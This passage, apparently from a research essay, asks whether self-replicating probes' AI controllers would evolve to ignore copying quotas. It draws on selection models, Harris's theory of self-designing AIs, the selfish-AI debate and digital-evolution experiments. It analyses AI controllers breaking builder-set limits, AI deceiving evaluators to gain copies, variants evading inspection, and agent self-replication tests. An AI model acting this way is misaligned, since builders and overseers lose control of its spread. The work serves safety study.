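A quota of three copies never limits any probe, so ignoring it brings no advantage. A quota of one limits half the probes and gives a large advantage to those that ignore it. The more a quota slows replication, the more strongly selection favors probes that ignore it.

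The same reasoning applies to controllers that give a quota slightly less weight without ignoring it. In the earlier example, where a third copy was worth 5, lowering the original penalty of 8 to 7.9, or even to 5.1, changes no decision and so has no effect on fitness. But a third copy would probably be worth more at some stars than at others. Suppose its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and every probe has material for three copies. A controller with a penalty of 8 makes the third copy 20 per cent of the time and averages 2.2 copies. With a penalty of 7.9, it makes the third copy 21 per cent of the time and averages 2.21, so *s* is about 0.0045. Controllers with that advantage would need about 3,000 generations to go from one in a million to parity. With a penalty of 4, *s* is 0.18 and the time falls to about 83 generations.

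A generation counter, by contrast, gives limit-ignorers no advantage until it expires, after which they have no competition. Suppose the counter starts at 24 with a quota of two, and in generation 10 one probe's counter stops counting down. Its descendants make two copies each, like all the other probes, so for the next 14 generations *s* is zero and the lineage stays at about one in a thousand of the population. Generation 24 has about 17 million probes, of which about 16,000 descend from the faulty one. The counters of all the others now read zero, so limit-keepers leave no copies, *m* is zero, and *s* = *M*/*m* − 1 has no finite value. All the probes in generation 25 belong to the lineage with the faulty counter.

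Under a cap per star system, the limit-ignorers' advantage changes as they spread. Suppose the cap is 100, the system is full, and each probe works for one generation and then wears out. Limit-keepers make only as many copies as the cap leaves room for. If one limit-ignorer and each of its descendants leave two copies, the result is the following sequence.

| Generation | Limit-ignorers | Limit-keepers |
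|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 4 | 96 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 |
| 7 | 128 | 0 |

*s* rises from about 1 at the start to about 2.8 by the step from generation 5 to generation 6, because the limit-keepers count the extra probes and copy themselves less in response. Obeying a cap that other probes ignore therefore speeds up the limit-keepers' replacement.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

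Controllers may differ by degrees, and copies may not match their parents. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, covers both complications. Let *z* be any quantity that varies among probes, such as the weight a controller gives to its limit, let *f* be a probe's fitness, and let a bar denote an average over the population. The change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next is

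Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + the average, over all copies, of (copy's *z* − parent's *z*).

The covariance is the selection term. It is negative when probes that value the limit more leave fewer copies than average. The mutation term covers any difference between a probe and its parent, including those caused by learning and deliberate redesign.

If half the controllers in a population attach a penalty of 8 to breaking the quota and leave two copies each, while the other half attach a penalty of 4 and leave three each, the average penalty is 6 and the average fitness is 2.5. Three of every five copies come from controllers with a penalty of 4, so if copies match their parents, the new average penalty is 5.6 and the selection term is −0.4.

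If loose inspection at each copying lets every copy's penalty drop 5 per cent below its parent's, the mutation term is −0.28 and the average falls to 5.32. If instead each copy recovered a sixth of the gap between its parent's penalty and the original value of 8, the mutation term would be +0.4 and the average would stay at 6 in that generation. Repairing goals at each copying can therefore preserve a limit against selection, but only if the repairs raise the average as much as selection lowers it.

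Researchers can separate the two terms by experiment. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes language-model agents that compete in a market, and varied copies of successful agents' instructions pass to the next generation. A neutral condition keeps the variation and inheritance but removes the incentives, so success no longer affects which instructions spread. If a trait changes as much in the neutral condition as in the market, selection did not cause the change.

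If *z* is fitness itself and copies match their parents, the mutation term vanishes and the equation becomes

Δ*f̄* = Var(*f*)/*f̄*.

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness rises until every remaining probe has the highest fitness present at the start. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and average fitness rises by 0.25/2.5, from 2.5 to 2.6. When limit-ignorers are one in a million and leave 2.2 copies each while limit-keepers leave 2, the rise is only about 0.00000002 copies per generation, so a record of average reproduction would be useless as a warning.

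The theorem assumes that each type's fitness stays fixed. Under a shared cap, or in a region that is running out of material, one probe's copies leave other probes fewer chances to copy themselves, and average fitness can fall even while selection continues.

The theorem can also fail when mutation is frequent. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives both equations and describes the effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest", in which a type that reproduces quickly can lose to a slower one if small alterations ruin most of its offspring. Suppose that limit-ignorers who skip inspections leave 2.4 copies each, but a fifth of those copies carry alterations that prevent them from reproducing. Limit-keepers leave two copies each, and one per cent of those have such alterations. The limit-ignorers then multiply by 1.92 per generation and the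 limit-keepers by 1.98. Limit-ignorers that kept up their inspections would avoid this loss.

### Controllers that design their successors

Biological mutations are mostly small and approximately reversible, but a self-modifying controller could design a successor very unlike itself. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces the usual model of mutation with an endless tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, each successor designs its own, and no program appears twice. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

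In this model, average fitness need not rise. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than its predecessor. Selection cannot act because there are no competing designs. The same could happen to probes if every controller changed its design at each copying and none kept the old one.

Immediate fitness is also a poor guide to which programs leave descendants in the long run, so Harris introduces the lineage exponent. If Z(*k*) is the size of a program's lineage after *k* generations, the exponent is the value that Z(*k*)^(1/*k*) approaches as *k* grows. It equals the long-run geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 multiplies by four every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 multiplies by 4.84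 in the same time and overtakes it, even though the first lineage has a higher arithmetic mean fitness of 2.5. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly argues that when the environment is risky, selection favours the behaviour with the highest compounded growth, which can be a mixture of serving humans and serving oneself.

A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's own descendants also belong to the ancestor's lineage. If a limit-keeping probe has even one limit-ignoring descendant, the probe's exponent is therefore at least as high as that descendant's, and its lineage may succeed in the long run through descendants that have abandoned its goal.

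Harris's takeover criterion extends the comparison of *M* with *m*. When all programs are divided into two groups, if one group's slowest long-run growth rate exceeds the other's fastest, its share of the population approaches 100 per cent. The criterion needs both rates because some lineages never settle to a steady rate of growth. Harris gives the example of a lineage whose fitness switches between 1 and 2 for periods that lengthen so rapidly that each one outweighs all the earlier ones. If only the fastest rates of the two groups differ, the group with the higher one repeatedly comes close to taking over, but the other may keep recovering.

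An additional assumption, which Harris calls η-locking, makes fitness converge on its maximum. Under this assumption, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and makes only further locked copies of itself. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper bound, *f**, the highest value that any reachable design can attain or approach. Finite material would impose such a bound on probes.

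The proof compares growth rates. Let the maximum fitness *f** be 2.4 and η be 0.1. Locked programs with fitness above 2.3 multiply by more than 2.3 in each generation, while programs with fitness of 2.3 or less multiply by at most 2.3. An unlocked program may have a fitness as high as 2.4, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies that join the fast-growing group, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 0.9 × 2.4, or 2.16. By the takeover criterion, the locked programs above 2.3 come to dominate. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.4, so nearly the whole population ends up near the maximum.

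Locking closely resembles the goal preservation that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends, which uses stored original minds and regular resets. But the theorem applies to whatever a program copies faithfully. If some lineages have locked in a strict quota and leave two copies per probe, while others have locked in a looser reading of the same quota and leave 2.2, the looser lineages still grow from one in a million to half the population in 145 generations, even though no controller ever changes its goals. Faithful copying prevents drift within each lineage, but it also preserves the differences between lineages that selection acts on.

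Locking would protect a limit if no limit-ignoring design were reachable, because *f** would then be the limit-keepers' own fitness. It would also protect the limit if no variant that departed from it reproduced faster than the original. Accurate copying alone guarantees neither condition, and the theorem leaves open whether designers could meet either one.

Harris's model leaves out several things that matter for probes. Programs cannot communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what others are doing, so no lineage can restrain another. The model also leaves out chance, because it tracks expected quantities. In the model, a design with a one in a billion chance of arising is always present in a tiny amount and can grow, whereas a real population of a million probes would probably not contain it. Harris also assumes that humans control fitness by allocating computing power. Nobody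 would do this for distant probes, whose reproduction would depend on material, distance and their own controllers' decisions.

One of Harris's results about human control is still relevant to external enforcement. If a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently, then under η-locking with bounded fitness both rise to their maximum. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. An inspector who decided by interview which probes could copy themselves would give an advantage to controllers that were good at seeming to respect the limit. A device that counted copies would not reward persuasion, though probes could still gain by tampering with it.

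### Whether selection would make controllers selfish

A small advantage in copying can spread a weaker limit through a population. Writers on AI disagree about how much else selection would do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI systems because they vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some will spread more than others. He expects selection to produce selfish systems, because he thinks the conditions under which animals evolve altruism, such as close kinship and repeated exchange of favours, will not hold between AIs and humans.

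His argument about side-constraints, which are rules an agent follows while pursuing its main goal, applies almost directly to probes. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it does better whenever breaking it helps it reach its goal. Similarly, a controller with a lower penalty for exceeding its quota behaves like its siblings at most stars and makes an extra copy at the others.

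Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, applies the word to an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if the AI does not know what a human is. A probe that ignored its copying limit would also be selfish in this sense, whether it valued copies for their own sake or only wanted to finish its survey sooner.

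In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions for natural selection are too weak to support a prediction of selfishness, since domesticated animals also meet them. Breeders let few aggressive dogs reproduce, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Companies and regulators likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they have reasons to reject those that seem hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication guarantees safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants, and people have also bred dogs to fight. When animals escape human control over their reproduction, they "go feral", and blind selection takes over. Boudry and Friederich agree that the outcome Hendrycks fears would be likely if AI systems escaped control in the same way and competed over many generations.

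Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are less reassured by breeding, arguing in their reply to Boudry (2026) that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but answers that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without understanding their genetics. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it.

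Probes are easier to classify. A probe that decides for itself whether to copy, many light years from anyone who could object, is feral by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. A breeder controls reproduction by looking at each new generation and deciding which variants may reproduce. The quota that a probe's builders install before launch cannot do this, and they have no further control over a variant that has stopped obeying it.

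Boudry and Friederich give another reason for doubt, which would apply even to feral probes. They suggest that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, choosing which features to develop and which to discard, so that selection would not be blind. But they also distinguish the direction of variation from the guidance of selection, and call the latter more consequential. A controller could plan its own successors, but it could not decide how many copies a rival lineage makes at another star. Among scattered probes, foresight would therefore direct variation within each lineage, but nobody would guide selection between lineages unless they found a way to restrain one another. Even a very wise lineage that kept its quota would be outnumbered by a less scrupulous one that copied faster.

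Partial control from outside could make matters worse. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the argument by Müller and colleagues that imperfect containment selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each limit-ignorer would leave 2.2 copies and each limit-keeper 2, but inspectors destroy a fifth of the limit-ignorers' copies. The limit-ignorers then average 1.76, and their share of the population falls. A variant that escapes detection leaves all 2.2, which is 10 per cent more than limit-keepers leave and 25 per cent more than detectable limit-ignorers leave.

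Hendrycks is therefore the better guide to what would happen to the limit, but Boudry's doubts still apply to the broader prediction. Boudry distinguishes the narrow, programmed goals of today's software from the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include a strong drive for self-preservation. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he argues that such drives must either come from programmers or emerge over thousands of generations of blind selection. The 24 generations needed to fill the Galaxy would be far too few for that. Weakening a quota requires much less, since the controller already has a reason to make more copies. But if probes kept replacing themselves every 1,000 years, a billion years would contain a million generations, and Boudry's estimate would no longer rule out new drives evolving.

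## What self-copying software does under selection

Nobody has observed probes reproducing, but researchers have observed self-copying programs over thousands of generations. These programs, often called digital organisms, run on a simulated computer that makes occasional copying errors, and compete for its memory or processor time. In a chapter on one such system, Ofria and Wilke quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the three conditions for natural selection and say that a computer is an obvious place to set them up. If the selection arithmetic is right, a program that copies itself slightly faster than its neighbours should take over without anyone choosing it.

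### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* in the early 1990s. Its memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program, the "ancestor", which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns running. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, mostly the oldest ones and those that make many errors. Variation comes from random bit flips. During copying, about one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies start with a copying error.

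The ancestor needed 839 processor cycles to make its first copy. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, about 375 programs filled the available memory, and a program could then spread only into space that others had lost. In *Evolutionary Optimization*, Ray reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 cycles, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor. An improvement of this size took a few hours of real time.

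The number of extra copies this speed brought depended on how the system divided processor time. Ray could give every program turns of the same length or make turn length proportional to program size. The table compares the two rules, with turns of 100 cycles under the first and one cycle per instruction under the second.

| | Ancestor (80 instructions) | Evolved program (22 instructions) | Advantage |
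|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per copy, equal turns | 8.4 | 1.5 | 5.75 times |
| Turns per copy, turns proportional to size | 10.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 times |

According to *Complex Structures*, another of the Tierra reports, selection favours more efficient copying under any settings, while the rule for sharing processor time determines whether programs shrink or grow. When the rule favoured large programs, one run produced programs with more than 23,000 instructions.

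Ray also varied the mutation rate. When mutations hit every program or every second program in each generation, the population often died out. Programs improved fastest, without that risk, when mutations hit one in four. At lower rates, down to one in 128, they improved more slowly. In runs that differed only in their random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at different sizes, some at 27 or 30 instructions instead of 22, apparently because no small change could improve them further.

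### Parasites in Tierra

The ancestor marks its beginning, its end and its copying routine with short patterns of instructions that do nothing else. In one mutant, a single flipped bit turned the mark on the copying routine into the mark for the end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but among ancestors they could reproduce by running their neighbours' copying routines. Tierra allows this because it prevents a program from writing in another's memory but not from reading or running the code there. Von Neumann had expected damage to the machinery of reproduction to be lethal, but these offspring could still reproduce by using the intact machinery of nearby programs.

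Programs of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites then evolved, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that could live among them. "Hyper-parasites" captured the parasites' processors, used them to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside close relatives. Programs of 27 instructions later invaded these groups by intercepting processors as they passed from one member to the next. All this took about a billion executed instructions.

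Tierra's ban on writing in another program's memory is a simple form of external enforcement, and none of the programs Ray describes broke it. The parasites succeeded by running other programs' copying code, which the ban allowed. Digital organisms have also evolved ways around a check meant to remove fast replicators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many cases in which evolving programs subverted researchers' intentions.

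### Avida and survival of the flattest

Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra, gives each program a region of memory that other programs cannot reach, which makes experiments easier to interpret. It can also reward a program with extra processor time for performing logical operations. *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* describes a typical run, in which a population of 5,000 programs descended from one handwritten ancestor evolved for 14,000 generations, with an average of 0.75 miscopied instructions per offspring. The most successful programs performed as many of the rewarded operations as possible. Selection preserves these operations because the extra processor time lets a program make more copies of itself. It would not preserve a probe's survey of a star system in this way if the survey took time and brought the probe no extra material.

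The Avida experiment most relevant to limit-keepers tested whether slow replicators can ever beat fast ones. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reviews it. The experimenters let each of 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations in two environments. According to Caltech, where several of them worked, the environments differed only in mutation rate, which was four times higher in one. In 12 of the 40 resulting pairs, the program from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50 per cent faster than its counterpart, and in two of those it was more than ten times faster.

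The experimenters then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won every time at low rates, but at high rates the slower one always drove it to extinction. In one pair the switch came at a rate of about 1.25, where a rate of 1 means that almost every copy carries some mutation.

This was the survival of the flattest that Harris describes. The slower programs had evolved under frequent mutation, and more of their mutated offspring still worked. The experimenters chose the name because they pictured a fast, fragile type as a narrow peak and a slower, robust type as a low, broad hill.

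Wilke and Adami give a simple model of the effect. Let σ be the speed at which a strain copies itself, μ the mutation rate, and α a measure of how easily mutations ruin the strain's offspring. The strain grows at the rate

σ × e^(−αμ).

A fast strain A and a slower strain B grow equally quickly when

μ = ln(σ_A/σ_B) / (α_A − α_B).

If A copies 10 per cent faster than B, and α is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, their populations grow equally fast at a mutation rate of 0.48, and B outcompetes A at higher rates. A single robust mutant can also invade an established population of faster programs. Wilke and Adami report that it has a chance of doing so if and only if the strain it founds would outgrow the established one, and that its own copying speed has little influence on that chance.

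Limit-keeping probes are unlikely to win as slower but sturdier replicators, because engineers aim for very low error rates. With Ellery and Eiben's target of 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit and the earlier trillion-bit description, μ is about 0.001. Even if every error ruined a limit-ignorer's copy (α = 1) and no error ever ruined a limit-keeper's (α = 0), the limit-keepers would win only if the limit-ignorers' advantage were below 0.1 per cent. To overcome an advantage of 10 per cent, μ would have to be about 0.095, or nearly one error for every ten copies. Learning and self-modification would change controllers more often than copying errors do, but they would not hold limit-ignorers back, because a controller that has come to value its quota less can still build a working probe.

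More robust programs also tend to copy more slowly. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) attributes their robustness to recoding that made their instructions depend less on one another and often slowed copying. Wilke and Adami wrote in 2003 that virologists had not yet clearly shown the effect in real viruses. Harris cites a 2007 virus experiment as confirming it.

### Neural programs that copy themselves

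Tierra and Avida programs copy themselves instruction by instruction. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021), each program instead trains a small neural network to write out the program's own text. When the network can do so without error, the program launches the output as a new program, which trains its own network from scratch. A program therefore takes as long to reproduce as its network takes to learn.

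To let the programs evolve, Schmidgall had each one produce two offspring with small random changes to the network's size and learning rate. At most 16 programs could run at once. When a new one exceeded that limit, a supervising program stopped the oldest, so a slow learner could be stopped before it reproduced.

The first programs took an average of 175 seconds to copy themselves, and over the course of 500 programs the average fell to 41 seconds. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the number of hidden neurons from 16 to about 31. Nobody had instructed the programs to learn faster or scored them on it. The result is modest because only a handful of settings could change and, as Schmidgall acknowledges, the programs' basic behaviour stayed the same.

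In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) had their networks do more but gave them less of a role in reproduction, since the simulator made the copies. A network's only task was to stay alive. In one test it had to keep a pole balanced on a cart, and it died when the pole fell. The networks occupied a row of 32 cells, and at every step each survivor had a chance of having a mutated copy placed in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. Around the 225th the average jumped to 1,500, and some time after the 300th a network appeared that never dropped the pole. Its copies soon filled the row, and deaths stopped.

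The researchers also bred networks on old video games, with death defined as losing or as the end of the game. In *Space Invaders*, where the player shoots down rows of aliens, the surviving networks destroyed every alien except one and then dodged its shots, because killing it would have ended the game. In *Pong*, a form of table tennis, they found a position from which the ball went back and forth forever. Selection favoured whatever delayed the end of the game, even though the games were built to be won. The networks did not abandon the goal of winning, because they never had it. A probe whose mission has a natural end would face similar selection if it stopped reproducing when the mission was finished.

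### Replicators from random code

The replicators described so far all descend from a program that somebody wrote, but others have appeared without such an ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs by random search, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) mentions Amoeba, a 1996 system by Andrew Pargellis in which self-copying programs evolved.

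Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a simulated "soup" with about 131,000 random strings of 64 characters each. Ten characters were instructions, some of which copied a character from one place to another, and the rest had no effect. The simulation repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated them again. Instructions in one string could overwrite either string, so a string might by chance turn its partner into a copy of itself. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, stable self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds, although nothing in the simulation rewarded copying. The same thing happened in other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. It has not happened in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where even the shortest handwritten replicators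 are much longer than in the other languages.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the replicators mostly to programs modifying themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google group, have since qualified this in *BFF*, using a detector that recognises a single replicator before it has spread. The soup needed on average about 5 million tested programs to produce its first replicator, compared with 29 million for strings drawn completely at random. But when about half the characters in the random strings were instructions, the first replicator turned up after about 450,000, far fewer than the soup needed.

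The takeover by replicators depended on interaction between programs. When the researchers prevented programs from building up longer stretches of copied code, replicators still appeared (somewhat more slowly if the restriction was tight) but did not take over. Random mutation of separate strings cannot lead to a takeover, since no string ever writes on another.

The same two steps exist among probes. The escape rate, *u*, describes the first appearance of a limit-ignorer, and the selection coefficient, *s*, describes its spread. An intervention can reduce one without changing the other. A replicator can also fail after it appears. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, when experimenters introduced a working, fairly complex replicator into an earlier system called Coreworld, it did not take over, and errors in its own copying eventually wiped it out.

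### AI agents

Most research on self-copying by AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, has tested whether they can do it at all. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an agent would need. The best of the five models tested succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 task groups, and in 9 of the 20 counting only the hardest version of each task. Researchers at Fudan University reported that year that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves. Much more capable models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

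There seems to be no published case of AI agents copying themselves, passing on their differences and displacing one another as a result. The 2025 tests measured whether an agent could copy itself but did not track its descendants. The simulated market mentioned earlier had inherited variation and selection, but the simulation made the copies rather than the agents. Schmidgall's programs come closest to meeting all these conditions, but they are tiny networks that can only reproduce.

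### Replicators without goals

Programs in Tierra copy themselves because their instructions run through a copying loop, not because they want to, and they contain no rule against further copies that a mutation could weaken. The experiments are therefore good evidence for one step in the argument about probes, which is that an inherited advantage in copying rate spreads through a crowded population even if nothing in it values copying or knows that selection is taking place. They don't show how often a controller's limit would weaken, or what a controller that wanted to keep the limit would do on meeting a sibling that ignored it.

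Foresight could help a controller either keep its copying limit or make more copies. A controller that valued its limit could recognise that a proposed change would raise its successor's copying rate and reject the change for that reason, which no digital organism can do. A controller that wanted more copies would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Knierim and colleagues cut the search for a replicator about 64-fold by choosing characters more sensibly, and a self-modifying controller could presumably search far more efficiently than that. Fitness can also fall in Harris's model, so the steady improvement seen in Tierra is a weak guide to lineages that redesign themselves.

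The conditions in these experiments also favoured evolution more than a probe's designers would. Ray built Tierra's language so that a mutated program would often still run, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not work. He noted that computer viruses and worms replicate without evolving. A probe's designers could deliberately use code that mutations usually break, much as Tipler proposed that a mutated copy should not work at all. The replicators that arose in Z80 code are some evidence against relying on this, since nobody designed that instruction set with evolution in mind. But their appearance does not show that they could go on evolving as Tierra's programs did. Tierra's rate of copying errors per copy was also at least 30 times the 0.001 that Ellery and Eiben's target implies for a probe.

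The crowding in these experiments is harder to extend to probes. In every experiment where one type of program replaced another, the two shared a small, full space, and the faster copier soon took room that the slower one would have used. Probes spreading into unsettled parts of the Galaxy would mostly copy themselves at stars no other probe had reached. A probe that ignored its copying limit would gain by reaching more stars first, but probes that kept to the limit would lose nothing until both kinds were heading for the same star.

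## Selection during expansion through a finite region of space

Tierra's programs competed for a fixed amount of memory over thousands of generations. Probes spreading from one star would have unoccupied stars to spread to, and selection would act only for the number of generations they took to reach them all. Two simple ways of counting give 37 and 10,000 generations.

### Two counts of generations

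If the number of probes doubles every generation, 37 doublings are enough to produce one for each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. Ellery's estimate of 24 generations is roughly what tripling would give. Over 37 generations, a 1 per cent advantage per generation multiplies the ratio of limit-ignorers to limit-keepers by 1.01³⁷, or 1.45, and a 10 per cent advantage multiplies it by about 34. Limit-ignorers that began as one probe in a million would finish as one in 700,000 with the 1 per cent advantage and one in 30,000 with the 10 per cent advantage.

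The other method is to count generations along a single line of descent. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so if each probe travels 10 light-years before it stops to copy itself, a line from one edge to the other has 10,000 generations. By the same formula, a 1 per cent advantage compounds over those generations to a factor of about 10⁴³, which would mean a complete takeover.

It takes 37 generations to make enough probes but 10,000 to carry them far enough. For 37 generations to be enough for both, a lineage starting at one edge would have to cover about 2,700 light-years per trip.

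The doubling cannot continue if trips are short. Space near the Sun contains about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. After *n* generations of 10-light-year trips, no probe is more than 10*n* light-years from home, and a sphere of that radius contains about 17*n*³ stars. By generation 17, doubling would have produced 131,000 probes, but only 82,000 stars would be within reach. From then on, most probes are surrounded by occupied stars, and growth happens at the frontier, the outer edge of the settled region. In a settled disc with a radius of 10,000 light-years, the outermost 10 light-years contain only about 0.2 per cent of the stars.

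The exponential formula assumes that every probe that ignores copying limits can turn its advantage into extra copies in every generation. Behind the frontier, the extra copies have no empty star to go to, so the factor of 10⁴³ is meaningless. The factor of 1.45 is calculated correctly, but it applies only to probes that make very long trips. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, similarly distinguishes models with short trips, which give evolutionary pressure many generations to act, from long-range settlement, which has few generations.

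### Sectors at the frontier

Imagine a straight frontier, and on it one probe whose descendants spread 1 per cent faster than everyone else's. While the rest of the frontier advances 1 light-year, the faster lineage can reach any star within 1.01 light-years of its starting point. Some of those stars lie off to the side, on the line that the ordinary probes are only now reaching. By Pythagoras's theorem, their sideways distance *y* satisfies

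1² + *y*² = 1.01²,

which gives *y* ≈ 0.14. The faster lineage therefore occupies a wedge-shaped sector that widens by 0.14 light-years on each side for every light-year of advance. After 100,000 light-years the sector is about 28,000 light-years wide. If the region is a square with sides of 100,000 light-years, the lineage has taken 14 per cent of it.

Hallatschek and Nelson (2008), in *Life at the front of an expanding population*, reach the same result for colonies of microbes. If one type advances *f* times as fast as its neighbours, the edge of its sector has a slope of √(*f*² − 1), which is 0.14 when *f* is 1.01. They also distinguish the speed of advance from the rate of reproduction. A type that reproduces 1 per cent faster advances 1 per cent faster when chance dominates which individuals reproduce at the frontier, but only 0.5 per cent faster when chance has little influence, which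 lowers the slope to 0.10.

Probes that leave a single home star form a round frontier. Its circumference grows as it moves outward, so a sector has to gain angle, and not just width, to increase its share. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, showed that the edges of a fitter type's sector then follow logarithmic spirals, and they tested the theory on colonies of baker's yeast. If a type appears when the frontier has radius R₀, then by the time the radius is R the type has gained an angle on each side of

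√(*f*² − 1) × ln(R/R₀).

A type that is 1 per cent faster widens its sector by about 5.6 degrees on each side with every doubling of the radius. The table treats the Galaxy as a flat disc and assumes that the faster type appears 100 light-years from home.

| Speed advantage | Slope of the sector's edge | Share of the frontier at 50,000 light-years | Growth in radius needed to take the whole frontier |
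|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 9% | 3 × 10³⁰ times |
| 1% | 0.14 | 28% | 4 billion times |
| 10% | 0.46 | 91% | 950 times |

A type that is 1 per cent faster thus ends with a substantial minority of the frontier, whereas under the exponential formula it would have taken all of it. If the same type appeared at 10,000 light-years instead of 100, it would end with 7 per cent. Because the slope depends on a square root, a tenth of the speed advantage still produces about a third of the sideways gain.

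These figures depend on the faster type advancing ahead of its neighbours. Lavrentovich and Nelson (2014), in *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers*, simulated colonies whose surface stays smooth, so a fitter cell gains only by winning contested spots more often. A 1 per cent advantage widened the sector by about 0.006 per side in flat colonies, instead of 0.14, and by about 0.05 in spherical ones. Their model suits probes that ignore copying limits and send more copies to contested stars without arriving sooner. A copying advantage without a speed advantage therefore helps much less at the frontier.

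### Gene surfing and spatial sorting

The formula for a sector describes a lineage that is already established. Before that, chance matters more at a frontier than in the earlier calculation for growing populations, which gave a new limit-ignorer an 84 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage. That calculation assumed that every probe could find room for its copies, but at a frontier, neighbours can spread in front of a lineage and cut it off from the empty stars.

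A circular frontier with a radius of 1,000 light-years and one settled system every 10 light-years has about 630 systems. By Lavrentovich and Nelson's formula, a lineage with no advantage has a 5.6 per cent chance of keeping part of the frontier however far it expands, so about 35 of the 630 lineages persist. If the ring stayed the same size while its probes wore out and replaced one another, a single lineage would eventually take it all, and each would have a one in 630 chance of doing so. For mutants with a small advantage on the surface of a sphere, Lavrentovich and Nelson found survival chances 100 or more times higher when the sphere was growing than when its size was constant.

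Biologists call the underlying process gene surfing. *The Rate of Beneficial Mutations Surfing on the Wave* explains that only the few pioneers at the front can reach empty space, and that their offspring tend to stay near the front and benefit too. A type can become common simply because its founder was near the front.

The review *Spatial structure* reports that ten times as many mutations reach high frequency in a microbial colony that expands outward as in one that grows uniformly. *Excess of mutational jackpot events in expanding populations* describes an experiment with yeast that switched permanently from red to green fluorescence at a known rate. Time-lapse films showed that most of the large green patches began near the front and grew until they lost contact with it. In *Mechanical interactions in bacterial colonies and the surfing probability of beneficial mutations*, some mutants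 that grew 8 per cent faster than their neighbours formed large sectors, but others fell behind the front and were trapped inside the colony.

Harmful mutations can surf as well. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* notes that experiments with *E. coli* have confirmed that these mutations accumulate in expanding populations. According to Hallatschek and Nelson, a slower type on a flat surface cannot hold the frontier forever, because its faster neighbours eventually close around it. But a finite expansion may end before that happens. In a newly settled Galaxy, some lineages of both kinds, limit-ignoring and limit-keeping, could therefore owe their territory to luck.

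Animals show a second effect, in which individuals that travel well accumulate at the edges of the range. *Spatial Sorting Drives Morphological Variation in the Invasive Bird, Acridotheris tristis*, a study of the common myna, calls this spatial sorting and distinguishes it from ordinary natural selection because it does not require differences in fitness. The best travellers reach the edge first and breed there, whether or not they leave more offspring than the birds behind them.

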